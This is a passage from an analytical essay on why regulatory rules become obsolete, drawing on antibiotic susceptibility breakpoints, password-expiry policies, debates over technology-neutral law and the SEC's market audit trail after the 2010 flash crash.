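Gupta and colleagues measured how much resistance American facilities missed by using obsolete breakpoints. They applied CLSI's current breakpoints to the MICs that 326 facilities had recorded between 2016 and 2020, then compared the results with what the facilities had reported. Of about 2.2 million Enterobacterales samples tested against meropenem and two similar drugs, the facilities reported 98.9 per cent as susceptible, and 98.4 per cent were susceptible under the current breakpoints. But of the 33,858 samples that were intermediate or resistant under the current breakpoints, the facilities had missed 8,973, or 26.5 per cent.

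So an obsolete breakpoint makes little difference to most patients but matters a great deal to the few whose bacteria fall in the gap. The study did not track those patients' outcomes. Its data came from Becton Dickinson, which makes the Phoenix and employed three of the five researchers. The gap also appeared to be closing by the end of 2020.

A missed case can also affect other patients, because hospitals isolate known carriers of carbapenem-resistant bacteria. Bartsch, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated this effect for Orange County, California, in *Impact of Delays*. In their computer model, simulated patients moved between the county's 28 hospitals, its 74 nursing homes and their own homes at rates taken from real admissions, and carriers could infect others during their stay. The old breakpoint correctly identified 76.3 per cent of resistant samples and the new one 90.1 per cent.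 With the new breakpoint, the simulated hospitals found and isolated more carriers, and the bacteria spread less.

CLSI published its new carbapenem breakpoints 32 to 42 months before the FDA passed them on to manufacturers. In the model, a delay of about that length, two and a half years, might have added 1,821 carriers (95 per cent confidence interval 1,010 to 2,632). A one-year delay added 264 carriers and a five-year delay added 8,498. The number rose much faster than the delay because each missed carrier could infect others, who then infected more.

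For these figures, Bartsch and colleagues assumed that every hospital screened patients arriving directly from another hospital or a nursing home, and that isolating a carrier halved the risk of transmission. Real hospitals are less consistent, so better detection would probably have prevented fewer cases than they estimated. They also assumed that every laboratory switched as soon as the new breakpoint became available. Two major manufacturers had still not installed it when the article went to press, so the full delay was longer than the one they modelled. The modelled cases are carriers, many of whom never fall ill.

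The article equates the 1,821 extra carriers with an average of 31 extra transmission events across the county's facilities, but doesn't explain how so few transmissions could produce so many carriers. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the total deserves less trust than its confidence interval suggests.

Bartsch and colleagues recommend keeping delays below a year and a half, because the increase in carriers was not statistically significant for shorter delays. That seems a weak reason for choosing a target. Their best estimate for a one-year delay was already 264 extra carriers, and whether a simulated difference reaches significance depends partly on how many times the researchers run the simulation.

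### The six-monthly review

Congress addressed the FDA's part of the delay through the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The Act moved breakpoints from individual drug labels to one FDA website, which opened a year later. It also let the agency recognise an outside body's breakpoints, in whole or in part, and required it to review them every six months.

By the formula for scheduled reviews, a six-month cycle should add an average of only three months' delay if the regulator accepts whatever is new at each review. The Act required the FDA to review CLSI's revisions but not to accept them, and by 2024 the two sets of breakpoints still differed in more than 100 places. According to Humphries and Simner, this was mainly because CLSI sometimes based a breakpoint on a higher dose than the FDA had approved, and because there were no clinical data for some species. In many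 cases the FDA recognised no breakpoint for a drug that doctors often used.

Cefazolin illustrates the first reason. Richter and colleagues recount that in 2010 CLSI lowered its breakpoint for serious infections to 1 microgram per millilitre. This value fell in the middle of the normal bacterial population, so repeated tests of one ordinary sample could give results on either side of it. In 2011 CLSI raised the breakpoint to 2, based on a higher dose that doctors frequently prescribed. The FDA did not recognise that value until October 2021, almost four years after it had opened the website. The software for the new test cards that bioMérieux released in 2023 still had the breakpoint of 1.

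A regulator can reasonably refuse a breakpoint that depends on a dose it has never judged safe and effective. But doctors were already using that dose, and a refusal left laboratories with an older breakpoint or none. A fixed timetable can make an agency decide sooner, but it can't settle a disagreement about what counts as enough evidence.

The Act also did not require manufacturers to update their tests. FDA officials told GAO that tests with outdated breakpoints "should be a rare occurrence", according to Xconomy's *Antibiotic Development* (2020), but the agency had surveyed them only once since December 2017, and that survey was unofficial and limited in scope. By then, the College's survey had found that more than a third of responding laboratories still used obsolete breakpoints, even for the most widely adopted revision.

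The FDA has since tried to make updates easier. Its guidance *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test (AST) System Devices* (2023) encourages makers seeking clearance for a machine to submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing how they will check a new breakpoint. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the maker can re-analyse data it already holds and change the label without another application. The agency extended the same treatment to many older machines, provided the maker had a cleared plan for a similar one. This removes much of the work of an update, but the guidance is not binding, and a plan covers only breakpoints that the FDA has recognised.

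### A deadline for laboratories

Since January 2024, the College of American Pathologists has required the laboratories it accredits to use current breakpoints and to adopt each new one within three years of its publication by the FDA. It was the first accreditor of American laboratories to require this. A laboratory whose machine is out of date must replace the machine or validate the new breakpoint itself.

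The three-year deadline is generous. If the FDA took 32 months to recognise a revision, as it did for some carbapenems, a laboratory could wait another 36 months and still comply. It would then be updating 68 months after CLSI had acted, which equals the longest delay in the Californian survey. The deadline mainly helps by ruling out delays of a decade. It may also create the customer demand that the FDA had been relying on, because laboratories that must update have a reason to press their suppliers.

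Some laboratories needed help to comply. CLSI, the College, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and two other organisations produced a *Breakpoint Implementation Toolkit* with instructions, spreadsheets and recommended sets of test bacteria. Redell and Tillotson warn that many such sets contain mostly very susceptible and very resistant bacteria. A machine can classify those almost perfectly and still make mistakes close to the new breakpoint, where the revision matters.

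Just as the deadline took effect, another rule threatened to stop laboratories from changing the breakpoints on cleared machines, which many would need to do. In American law, such a change creates a "laboratory-developed test". The FDA had long chosen not to regulate these tests as medical devices, but in May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in that regulation. It planned to spare tests already in use and tests that served an unmet need of patients within the laboratory's own health system. Reference laboratories, which test samples for other hospitals, would have needed FDA clearance for new tests. Clearance required an FDA-recognised breakpoint, and many combinations of drug and bacterium had none.

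On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rule, holding that the FDA had exceeded its authority. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes the case as having sweeping implications for laboratories and patients. The FDA did not appeal, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) by AABB, which had joined other health care organisations in opposing the rule. On 19 September the FDA restored the old text by deleting ten words that had extended its definition of a diagnostic product to include products made by laboratories, as Gonzalez (2025) explains in *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*.

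Laboratories can therefore still update thresholds before their suppliers do, and patients still depend on how well each laboratory validates its own changes. The FDA's rule would have put more of these changes under outside review, but it would also have left some known errors in place for longer.

### Recognition by default

Until January 2025, the FDA's website listed each breakpoint the agency accepted, so a breakpoint it had not yet considered was not recognised. The FDA now recognises whole CLSI documents and lists only its exceptions and additions. For example, the FDA's page for ciprofloxacin lists its rejection of CLSI's breakpoint for *Acinetobacter*, while CLSI's breakpoint for *E. coli* applies without an entry.

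The FDA now recognizes a CLSI breakpoint unless it says otherwise, whereas it used to recognize only those it had explicitly accepted. This matters most for rare bacteria, for which no company is likely to pay for a clinical trial. Many of CLSI's breakpoints for these bacteria rest on old data and had guided treatment for decades without FDA recognition. Test manufacturers can now seek clearance for tests that use these breakpoints.

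The FDA still has work to do each year, because in 2025 it recognised named editions, including the 35th edition of CLSI's main document, and CLSI publishes a new edition annually. The agency's *Notices of Updates* page restated the default, with its exceptions, as of 20 March 2026. That month CLSI was still publishing a list of differences between the two sets of breakpoints. Humphries and Simner had warned that government funding cuts might leave FDA staff with less time for the joint work.

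It is too early to tell how much the recent changes have helped. In *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints*, Nkwata, England and colleagues (2024) studied 741 hospitals that reported resistance data to the CDC in 2022. Between 75 and 93 per cent had adopted revised breakpoints, depending on the drug and bacterium. That looks much better than the results of the College's 2019 survey, but these hospitals had volunteered at least nine months of detailed data and may have had better-run laboratories than most. Any improvement also came before the College's deadline took effect.

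No comparable national figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to have appeared, and the best recent evidence concerns the machines. In July 2025 the FDA showed that most major manufacturers had submitted label changes, and GAO then closed its recommendation that the FDA monitor outdated tests. BioMérieux has also begun replacing its older test cards, which will eventually force American laboratories to stop using cards with obsolete breakpoints. But a hospital may not have installed the update even if the label has changed. Accredited laboratories have until January 2028 to adopt breakpoints that the FDA first recognised in January 2025.

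### Europe's breakpoints and the WHO's list

The European Medicines Agency gave the task of setting breakpoints to the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST), which issues new tables every year. The agency does not publish a competing set, so EUCAST's revisions do not need a second body's recognition.

The United States also approves machines differently. Elsewhere, Simner and colleagues report, manufacturers may update breakpoints without further formal approval. This can work because, according to the American Society for Microbiology's article, many countries use an international standard that judges a machine by how closely its MICs match those of a reference method. That accuracy does not depend on where the breakpoint lies, so a new breakpoint can come into use at once. American clearance also tests whether the machine puts samples in the right category,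 and the categories change every time the breakpoints are revised.

The American approach can catch a machine that is accurate overall but makes errors near the new breakpoint, as the Vitek 2 does with ceftazidime. The international approach avoids years of delay in the many cases where the machine was already accurate. For drugs like meropenem, the delay looks like the greater danger.

Simner and colleagues' lower figures for foreign laboratories fit this explanation but do not prove it, because those laboratories were spread over 76 countries, many of them outside Europe, and had chosen to take part in an American quality programme. Even among them, about a fifth had not adopted the 2010 breakpoints, so faster approval still left work for laboratories to do.

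The World Health Organization (WHO) updates a different kind of stewardship rule, its AWaRe list, every two years. The list, introduced in 2017, sorts antibiotics into three groups. Access drugs are first choices for common infections, Watch drugs carry a higher risk of resistance, and Reserve drugs are for infections that few other drugs can treat. When a drug moves between groups, no company has to reprogram a machine or obtain clearance. But the list is advice, and it changes prescribing only where governments and hospitals write it into their own guidelines.

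Revising a classification also changes the statistics that depend on it. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set a target for Access drugs to make up at least 70 per cent of human antibiotic use worldwide by 2030. If the WHO moved a drug with 5 per cent of a country's use from Access to Watch, that country's Access share would fall by five percentage points even if doctors prescribed exactly as before. Revising breakpoints has the same effect. Nkwata and colleagues found that 14.9 per cent of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* samples counted as non-susceptible to carbapenems in hospitals with the revised breakpoints, compared with 10.1 per cent in hospitals without them. The revised breakpoints probably account for at least part of that difference.

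Keeping the original measurements makes this problem manageable. Ali, Webb and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of minimum inhibitory concentration data* that if hospitals send the CDC their MICs as well as the words "susceptible" or "resistant", analysts can apply one set of breakpoints to every hospital, including those that have not updated theirs. Gupta and colleagues could find the 8,973 missed samples only because the facilities had kept the MICs.

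## How a rule becomes obsolete

A rule becomes obsolete when it is still in force but no longer achieves its purpose because its subject has changed. For example, once antimicrobial resistance has spread, a laboratory can correctly apply an old breakpoint (the threshold for classifying a microbe as susceptible or resistant to a drug) and still get the wrong result.

Failures other than obsolescence can look the same to a patient or a customer but need different remedies. Some rules were bad from the start. In 1919 New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, supposedly to protect their health. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) notes that women complained the real aim was to give their jobs to men. Sometimes there is no rule at all. Buy Now Pay Later, a form of credit that shops offer at the checkout, took about six years to come under British financial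 regulation, according to *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). A sound rule can also go unenforced, for example when inspectors cannot check a fishing quota.

If a rule is failing but would achieve its purpose if everyone obeyed it, the problem is enforcement. A rule is obsolete if full compliance would have achieved its purpose when it was written but would not today.

### Assumptions that stop being true

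*Recurring Dilemmas*, by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), argues that a new technology causes legal trouble when it lets people do something lawmakers hadn't allowed for. Traffic law, for example, limits how fast people may drive, because cars can go fast enough to kill, but not how high, because cars don't fly. An electric can opener saves time but causes no legal trouble, because it doesn't upset any assumption behind the law. Bennett Moses finds that the common description of law and technology as a race that law always loses explains little.

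She sorts the problems into four kinds. A new activity may need a law of its own. It may be unclear how an old rule applies. For example, a rule giving custody to "the mother" became ambiguous once in vitro fertilisation allowed a woman to give birth to another woman's genetic child. A rule may also start to cover too much or too little. If a town bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, the ban will exclude a silent car but not a noisy one that hovers overhead. Finally, a rule may become obsolete.

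Barbed wire made the fencing laws of some American states obsolete. To protect the open range, legislators had let farmers claim for damage by stray cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. This favoured cattle owners as long as fencing a large farm was expensive. Barbed wire made it cheap, farmers fenced their land, and laws meant to let animals roam no longer had that effect, even though legislators had not drafted them badly. Bennett Moses thinks this sets technological change apart, since critics can accuse lawmakers of reacting slowly but not necessarily of making a mistake at the start.

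She thinks rules rarely lose their justification altogether. More often, one part goes out of date, such as a number, a category or a required practice, or people learn to get around the rule.

### Numbers and categories

In the early twentieth century, many American states barred people under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, or about 2.3 miles an hour. The limit was presumably meant to identify lifts fast enough to need an adult at the controls. It stopped doing so once ordinary lifts ran faster and passengers pressed the buttons themselves. Any number used as a proxy for danger can become obsolete in this way. Rules on how accurately trading firms must set their clocks have the same weakness, as do AI rules that apply above a certain amount of computing.

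Legal categories fail when the thing they describe is replaced. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tape. Most copying then moved to the internet, where the Act did not apply. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal the Act, because it does no harm. But the copyright owners it was supposed to help need a different law.

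Courts sometimes update an outdated category themselves. American courts used to require testimony from a business record's author unless the record was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so businesses had no original to produce, only a printout made for the trial. Many courts changed the rule to admit printouts.

### Forced password changes

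For decades, organisations made people change their passwords every few months, or even monthly. When security experts first proposed this, cracking a password by repeated guessing would have taken several months, according to *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018), so a monthly change could keep the user ahead of an attacker. Forced changes were also meant to shut out intruders who had obtained a password without the user noticing.

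*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) traces the usual password rules to "past security concerns". Computers became so fast that people could no longer change passwords faster than attackers could crack them, as Chiasson and van Oorschot had shown elsewhere.

Whether changing a password shut out an intruder depended on the new password people chose, and for over 25 years nobody measured that on a large scale. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university. They had a program take an old password and try the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or replacing an "s" with a dollar sign.

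When the program could make unlimited guesses, as a thief with a stolen password file can, it found the new password in 41 per cent of accounts, taking less than three seconds per account on average. When it had only a few tries, as on a login page, it succeeded in 17 per cent.

These figures come from one university, and strong passwords may be under-represented because the researchers could compare only the passwords they had cracked. Most accounts withstood the attack, so a forced change did stop some intruders, but far fewer than its defenders had assumed.

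Habib and colleagues surveyed people about their passwords at work and found no sign, in 356 usable responses, that password expiry led users to pick weaker passwords or reuse ones from other accounts. Critics had feared that tired users would do one or the other. Respondents did report tricks such as adding a digit to the old password, so the new passwords were probably no stronger than the old ones. Even so, 82 per cent believed that expiry made a break-in less likely.

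The practice also took a lot of time. In an earlier survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each, the estimated time spent on changes was 12.4 hours a year per employee if passwords expired every 90 days. That is about 20 minutes per change, which seems high, but even a quarter of that would take each employee about three hours a year.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US government systems, reversed its advice on changing passwords in 2017. Its new guideline said that organisations "should not" require periodic changes, and should require a new password only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one. NIST's FAQ, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, explains that periodic changes give "a false sense of security", since attackers can apply the same common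 alterations that users make to their old passwords. The guideline's 2025 edition, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, replaced "should not" with "shall not", which turned the advice into a prohibition.

Other rules were slow to follow. Rolling Thunder Security, a website on security practice, points out that many standards and policies refer to NIST's guideline or borrow its language. But NIST's text binds only government systems, and in August 2018 Habib and colleagues noted that the payment card industry's standard and the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 both still recommended regular changes. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST to word its draft more plainly because many security professionals he had worked with thought it still recommended expiry. Some websites still required a new password every month or two after the 2025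 edition came out.

NIST withdrew the advice seven years after the study by Zhang and colleagues and forbade the practice 15 years after it. Organisations only had to stop the practice, whereas the laboratories with old breakpoints had to wait for a manufacturer.

The rule requiring monthly password changes only partly became obsolete. When cracking a password took months, changing it monthly did keep users ahead of attackers. But there is little reason to think that people in the 1980s chose new passwords more imaginatively than people in 2010, so forced changes may always have been a poor way to shut out an intruder. A regulator that tracked the speed of computers would have noticed that cracking had become faster, but someone had to look at the passwords themselves to find out how predictably people changed them.

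### Working around a rule

People also found ways to obey the password rule without giving up their passwords. Zhang and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a system that kept a list of each user's most recent passwords and would not accept them. One man changed his password repeatedly until his favourite dropped off the list, then went back to it. Their own university prevented this by banning reuse for a year, and many of its users made the small changes that the program could guess.

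Some rules become obsolete because people change their behavior to avoid them. Bennett Moses contrasts railways, which nobody invented to escape the law, with tax loopholes, where a lawyer rearranges a client's affairs so that a provision no longer covers them. A regulator can wait for a technology to settle down, but can't expect tax avoidance to do the same, because advisers start looking for a new loophole as soon as the last one closes.

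Bennett Moses also counts a rule as obsolete if technology has made it too expensive to enforce, as radar detectors may do to a speed limit. That definition seems too broad, because the limit would still serve its purpose if drivers obeyed it, and police with better equipment could enforce it again without any change to the rule.

### The case for general law

If naming a technology makes a rule age, the obvious remedy is a technology-neutral rule, which states a duty or an outcome without naming a technique or product. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a strong version of this case. He thinks legislators should mostly leave new technology to the general law that already exists. His argument has four premises:

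1. General law, such as the law of negligence, fraud, defamation and defective products, already covers most of the harm that people do with a new technology.
2. Rules written for one technology age fastest, because legislators cannot foresee how it will develop or how people will use it.
3. Outdated rules are hard to remove, because rulemaking is slow and established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.
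4. Courts can adapt general law case by case, once they know the facts.

Defamation illustrates the first premise. OpenAI's ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No legislature had written a law about defamation by chatbots, but under American law the main questions are whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, which usually means being at least careless. A person need not have composed the words. In 1983 a Georgia court accepted that a telephone company could be liable for a misprint in its directory that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear".

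Dickinson also covers accidents and deceptive web design, but three well-chosen fields cannot show that general law covers "most" cases. He admits that general law is hard to apply when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can say whose mistake that was. Courts could leave the victim without compensation or make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, but either choice would make new law.

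General law can also become obsolete. In 1842 an American court held that railway workers accepted the risks of their job, partly because they were in the best position to prevent accidents. After power brakes and automatic couplers were invented, the railways were better placed to prevent accidents, but the old doctrine gave them little reason to buy the equipment. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 a technology-specific statute finally required safety equipment and stopped railways that lacked it from arguing that workers had accepted the risks.

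### Do specific rules age fastest?

The lift and tape laws support the second premise, but Dickinson's longest case study fits it less well. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, making it an offence to "exceed authorized access" to certain computers. In 1996 it extended the Act to practically every machine connected to the internet. Read literally, the Act could then criminalize checking private email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, by six votes to three. The Act was about one technology, but its broad wording caused the trouble.

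The European Union's AI Act had a similar problem before it became law. According to *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026), the first draft, from April 2021, deliberately avoided technical detail and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as health care or policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could suggest a diagnosis, write a story or produce software with the same model. Parliament responded by adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Schrepel says this replaced the Act's architecture, which seems too strong, since the final Act kept its risk categories for particular uses. But he is right that even a generous reading of the draft could not have given such a model a single purpose. Legislators could fix the problem fairly easily only because they had not yet adopted the Act.

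Bennett Moses shows why broader wording eventually stops helping. A law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes excludes any other kind of brake that works as well. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road treats all brakes equally, but it excludes a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A law against harmful collisions would allow that car. The broadest law would impose a duty to "act so as to preserve human life". No invention could make that duty obsolete, but manufacturers couldn't use it to design a car.

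She advises writing a law around the highest-level goal that still works in practice. How high that is depends on the technology of the day. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to give stations separate frequencies. A duty to avoid interference by any suitable means would have been more neutral, but broadcasters would have had no other method that worked.

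The well-known examples of obsolete rules are also a biased sample. People remember an old law about lift operators because it is funny, but few people write about a technical rule that has worked without trouble for 40 years. Without a count of both, it is hard to say that specific rules become obsolete fastest, although they probably need changing more often.

Frequent rule changes matter less if they are easy to make. The third premise therefore holds for statutes and contested regulations, but much less for routine rules and technical standards, which are easier to change.

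### Where the updating goes

The main objection to general duties is that somebody still has to work out what they require each time the technology changes. When the legislature leaves the text unchanged, courts, agencies and examiners do this work instead.

Courts are slow to adapt old rules to new technology, despite Dickinson's fourth premise. The Supreme Court settled the meaning of the computer fraud law 35 years after Congress passed it, and lower courts had disagreed for decades. Judges can decide only the disputes that people bring to them. Bennett Moses wants judges to read rules in light of their purpose, but she expects more from agencies, which have technical staff and can act sooner. In 2007 she could point to the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an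 agency's reading now carries less weight in court.

European data protection law illustrates how much updating a technology-neutral statute can need. It covers security cameras and employee monitoring through broad principles rather than specific rules. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, supports this approach but warns that broad principles can be hard to apply without guidance. Between 1995 and 2018, the EU's data protection authorities jointly adopted more than 250 guidelines, or about 11 a year. This steady supply of guidance allowed the statute to stay the same, but people who understood the technology had to write each guideline.

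Guidance is also harder than a statute for outsiders to follow and challenge. Dickinson makes this complaint about agencies that use guidance to avoid open rulemaking, but it applies equally to the general consumer protection law he favours when an agency decides what counts as unfair.

An outdated requirement can be even harder to see when it exists in an examiner's judgement rather than in a written rule. Suppose a rule required only "adequate security". An examiner who learned the job when experts recommended changing passwords every 90 days might mark down a company that had dropped the practice. The requirement would be as obsolete as a written one, but there would be no text to criticise or amend.

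General duties are also harder to apply. A driver can read a posted speed limit but has to guess what a court will call unreasonable under a general standard of reasonable speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998. A precise rule takes more work to write, and that work is worthwhile when many people face the same situation for a long time. A standard works better when situations vary or change quickly, provided that whoever applies it keeps up with the changes.

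### A regulator's view

Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), mostly favours general duties. In a June 2026 speech to an industry conference on AI, he said that technology was moving much faster than many approaches to regulation and that "Legislation will never keep up." He said some areas would still need detailed rules, but in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". He wanted the FCA to do more "stewardship", meaning helping firms through technological change and working with them to understand new risks. He also said the FCA had not waited six years to intervene on Buy Now Pay Later.

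*Our emerging regulatory approach to Big Tech and Artificial Intelligence* (Rathi, 2023) had already described the FCA's approach as based on outcomes and principles, including the regime that holds senior managers personally responsible. The FCA also has a practical reason to avoid new rules. City AM's *FCA chief* explains that the regulator must by law consult the industry on each one, which can take several months, and that it has chosen not to write prescriptive rules for AI.

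Rathi is well placed to know how slow rulemaking is, but he also runs an agency that gains discretion when legislators write less. In the 2026 speech, he offers no evidence that stewardship catches problems sooner, but he promises a publication on good and poor AI practice later in the year. Firms will probably treat it as a guide to what the FCA expects, so FCA staff will have to keep it current much as they would a rule.

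### Early signs

A regulator can act before a rule fails completely. The cases above suggest several warning signs, though nobody seems to have tested how reliable they are.

The clearest sign that a rule has become obsolete is that harm continues even though nearly every firm complies. More inspections might help if most firms were breaking the rule, but they won't when nearly all of them already obey it. The rule may still be sound if it deals with only one of several causes of the harm. To find out, the regulator can check whether the recent harm came about in a way the rule was supposed to prevent.

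A rise in requests for exemptions is another sign that a rule is becoming obsolete. Under the common law, carriers had to deliver goods to the customer's premises. Railways could hardly do this, and courts had to adjust several such rules for them. Companies also ask for exemptions to save money, so their reasons matter more than the number of requests. A request deserves attention when the applicant can show that its own method achieves the rule's purpose.

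Other signs would appear in records that agencies often keep anyway:

- A rule covers a shrinking share of a growing activity, as the 1992 Act did when copying moved from tape to the internet.
- Cases drift away from the original target, as when employers used an anti-hacking law in workplace disputes.
- Products cluster just below a threshold, which suggests that firms are designing around it.
- The body whose advice a rule copied has changed its mind. Anyone who had based a password policy on NIST's advice could have noticed this in 2017.

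Bennett Moses proposes a more systematic check. For each new technology, a reviewer lists what it makes possible and what it replaces, then asks whether each existing rule's purpose depended on conditions before the technology. She admits that doing this rigorously could take a working lifetime, although experience usually narrows the search.

Finding out that a rule is obsolete would take much less time if its drafters wrote down their assumptions. One assumption behind forced password changes was that cracking a password takes months. A technician could have tested that every year on an ordinary computer. Schrepel argues that regulators also need triggers, which determine when an observation should lead to a change. Here the trigger could have been a cracking time shorter than the interval between password changes.

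## High-frequency trading: supervising markets faster than the regulator's records

A trigger works only if the regulator can observe the event that should set it off. In 2010, American stock market regulators needed almost five months to work out what had happened during one afternoon of trading. They then ordered a better record, which took 14 years to build and, by the time it was finished, had to hold about ten times as much data as its designers had planned for.

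### How a speed race works

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. These offers can go out of date instantly. Suppose a firm offers to sell units of an index fund at £10.00, and then the price of futures on the same index jumps in Chicago, making each unit worth £10.01. The firm wants to cancel its offer, but other fast firms have seen the same jump and want to buy at £10.00 before it does.

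The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so even if ten firms with identical machines see the news at the same moment, one gets the profit and the rest get nothing. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping. Because the news is public, a firm gains by being faster than its rivals, not by understanding it better. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links, undersea cables and computer space beside the exchange. In about a decade they went from measuring the race in thousandths of a second to millionths, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*.

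Two of these three economists worked for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which used its legal powers to get the data from the London Stock Exchange. They analysed about 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

The data had to include orders that failed. An ordinary market data feed records only changes to the order book, so it includes the winner's trade but not the attempt of a firm that tried to buy a moment too late. The exchange does send that firm a rejection message, and the researchers used these messages to find the races. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

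As far as Aquilina and colleagues know, nobody in universities, industry or government had used such data before. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had investigated high-frequency trading without it. The SEC's market data system, MIDAS, does not record the failed attempts.

Most commonly, the winner of a race beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and races made up 22 per cent of the trading volume in those shares. This percentage depends on what counts as "almost the same time", and it rose to 44 per cent when the researchers allowed up to three milliseconds (thousandths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange.

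An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. Six firms won 82 per cent of all races. The researchers estimated the total at £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion in share markets worldwide, though they extrapolated the second figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange. They calculated that investors' trading costs would fall by 17 per cent if exchanges ended the races, for example by collecting orders into frequent batches. The cost of the races would be noticeable to a large fund, though hardly to a household saving for retirement.

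Lobbyists for the trading firms had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and the writer Michael Lewis had called the market rigged. Without records of the failed orders, a regulator had little basis for judging who was right. Even with that data, the researchers did not publish their first answer until 2020, more than four years after the trades.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 5 per cent in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60 per cent of their price, and some that had been trading at $30 or more sold for a penny.

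Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn, so that orders to sell found nobody on the other side. To test this, SEC staff had to rebuild the order books of thousands of shares and see when the offers to buy had disappeared. They had no single record to work from. The SEC (2012) described the sources they did have when it later adopted a rule to replace them:

- "Blue sheets", which brokers supplied on request, named the customer. They covered only completed trades, and gave the date of each trade but not the time.
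- Clearing reports gave only daily totals for each firm.
- FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, had an audit trail of its members' orders, but it left out activity on the exchanges and did not identify customers. FINRA rejected almost 425,000 faulty reports a day on average.

When staff combined the audit trails, they could not remove all the duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They instead used order-book data from the four exchanges that could provide it, more than 5.3 billion records in total. Their reconstruction took nearly five months and covered only an estimated 90 per cent of the day's activity.

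The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had finished a detailed analysis of the main share-index future by early July, about two months after the crash. That contract trades on a single exchange, which probably explains much of the CFTC's lead over the SEC. The two agencies could not show that offers to buy had dried up first in the futures market and then in shares until the SEC's staff had caught up. By then regulators had begun a trial of trading pauses for individual shares without knowing what had caused the crash.

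Better records would have shortened the investigation, but they don't guarantee that anyone finds a culprit quickly. It took US authorities until April 2015 to charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating that same futures contract, even though the exchange had held records of his orders all along. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

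The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the crash, so work on it had presumably started earlier. The system was to follow every order in American shares and listed options from the moment it began, through each broker and exchange, until someone executed or cancelled it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the later dates:

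| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes the rule | May 2010 | – |
| SEC adopts it as Rule 613 | July 2012 | 26 |
| SEC approves the exchanges' plan for the system | November 2016 | 52 |
| Exchanges report that the system is complete | July 2024 | 92 |

A study that measured only the time from proposal to final rule would record 26 of the 170 months, or about 15 per cent of the delay. Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA, many of which compete with one another, to design the audit trail themselves and submit a joint plan within 270 days. More than four years passed before the SEC approved a plan. The exchanges then hired a contractor, Thesys, and replaced it with FINRA in 2019. Brokers began reporting in stages from 2020.

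The exchanges themselves reported to the SEC that the system was completed on 15 July 2024. Regulators benefited somewhat from it before then. FINRA was confident enough in the new data to retire its old audit trail in September 2021. Two years later, Jaime Lizárraga, then an SEC commissioner, said the unfinished system was already informing new rules and helping staff study how well brokers executed customers' orders (Lizarraga (2023), in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*).

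The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time, and estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to build, assuming the industry would have to start from scratch. After objections about cost and feasibility, the final rule set a deadline of 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a crash.

Rule 613 allowed for change by requiring a compliance officer to review the system regularly and recommend improvements as markets and technology develop. But nobody has to act on the recommendations, and the rule's designers could not have guessed how much trading there would be.

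### Costs, privacy and control

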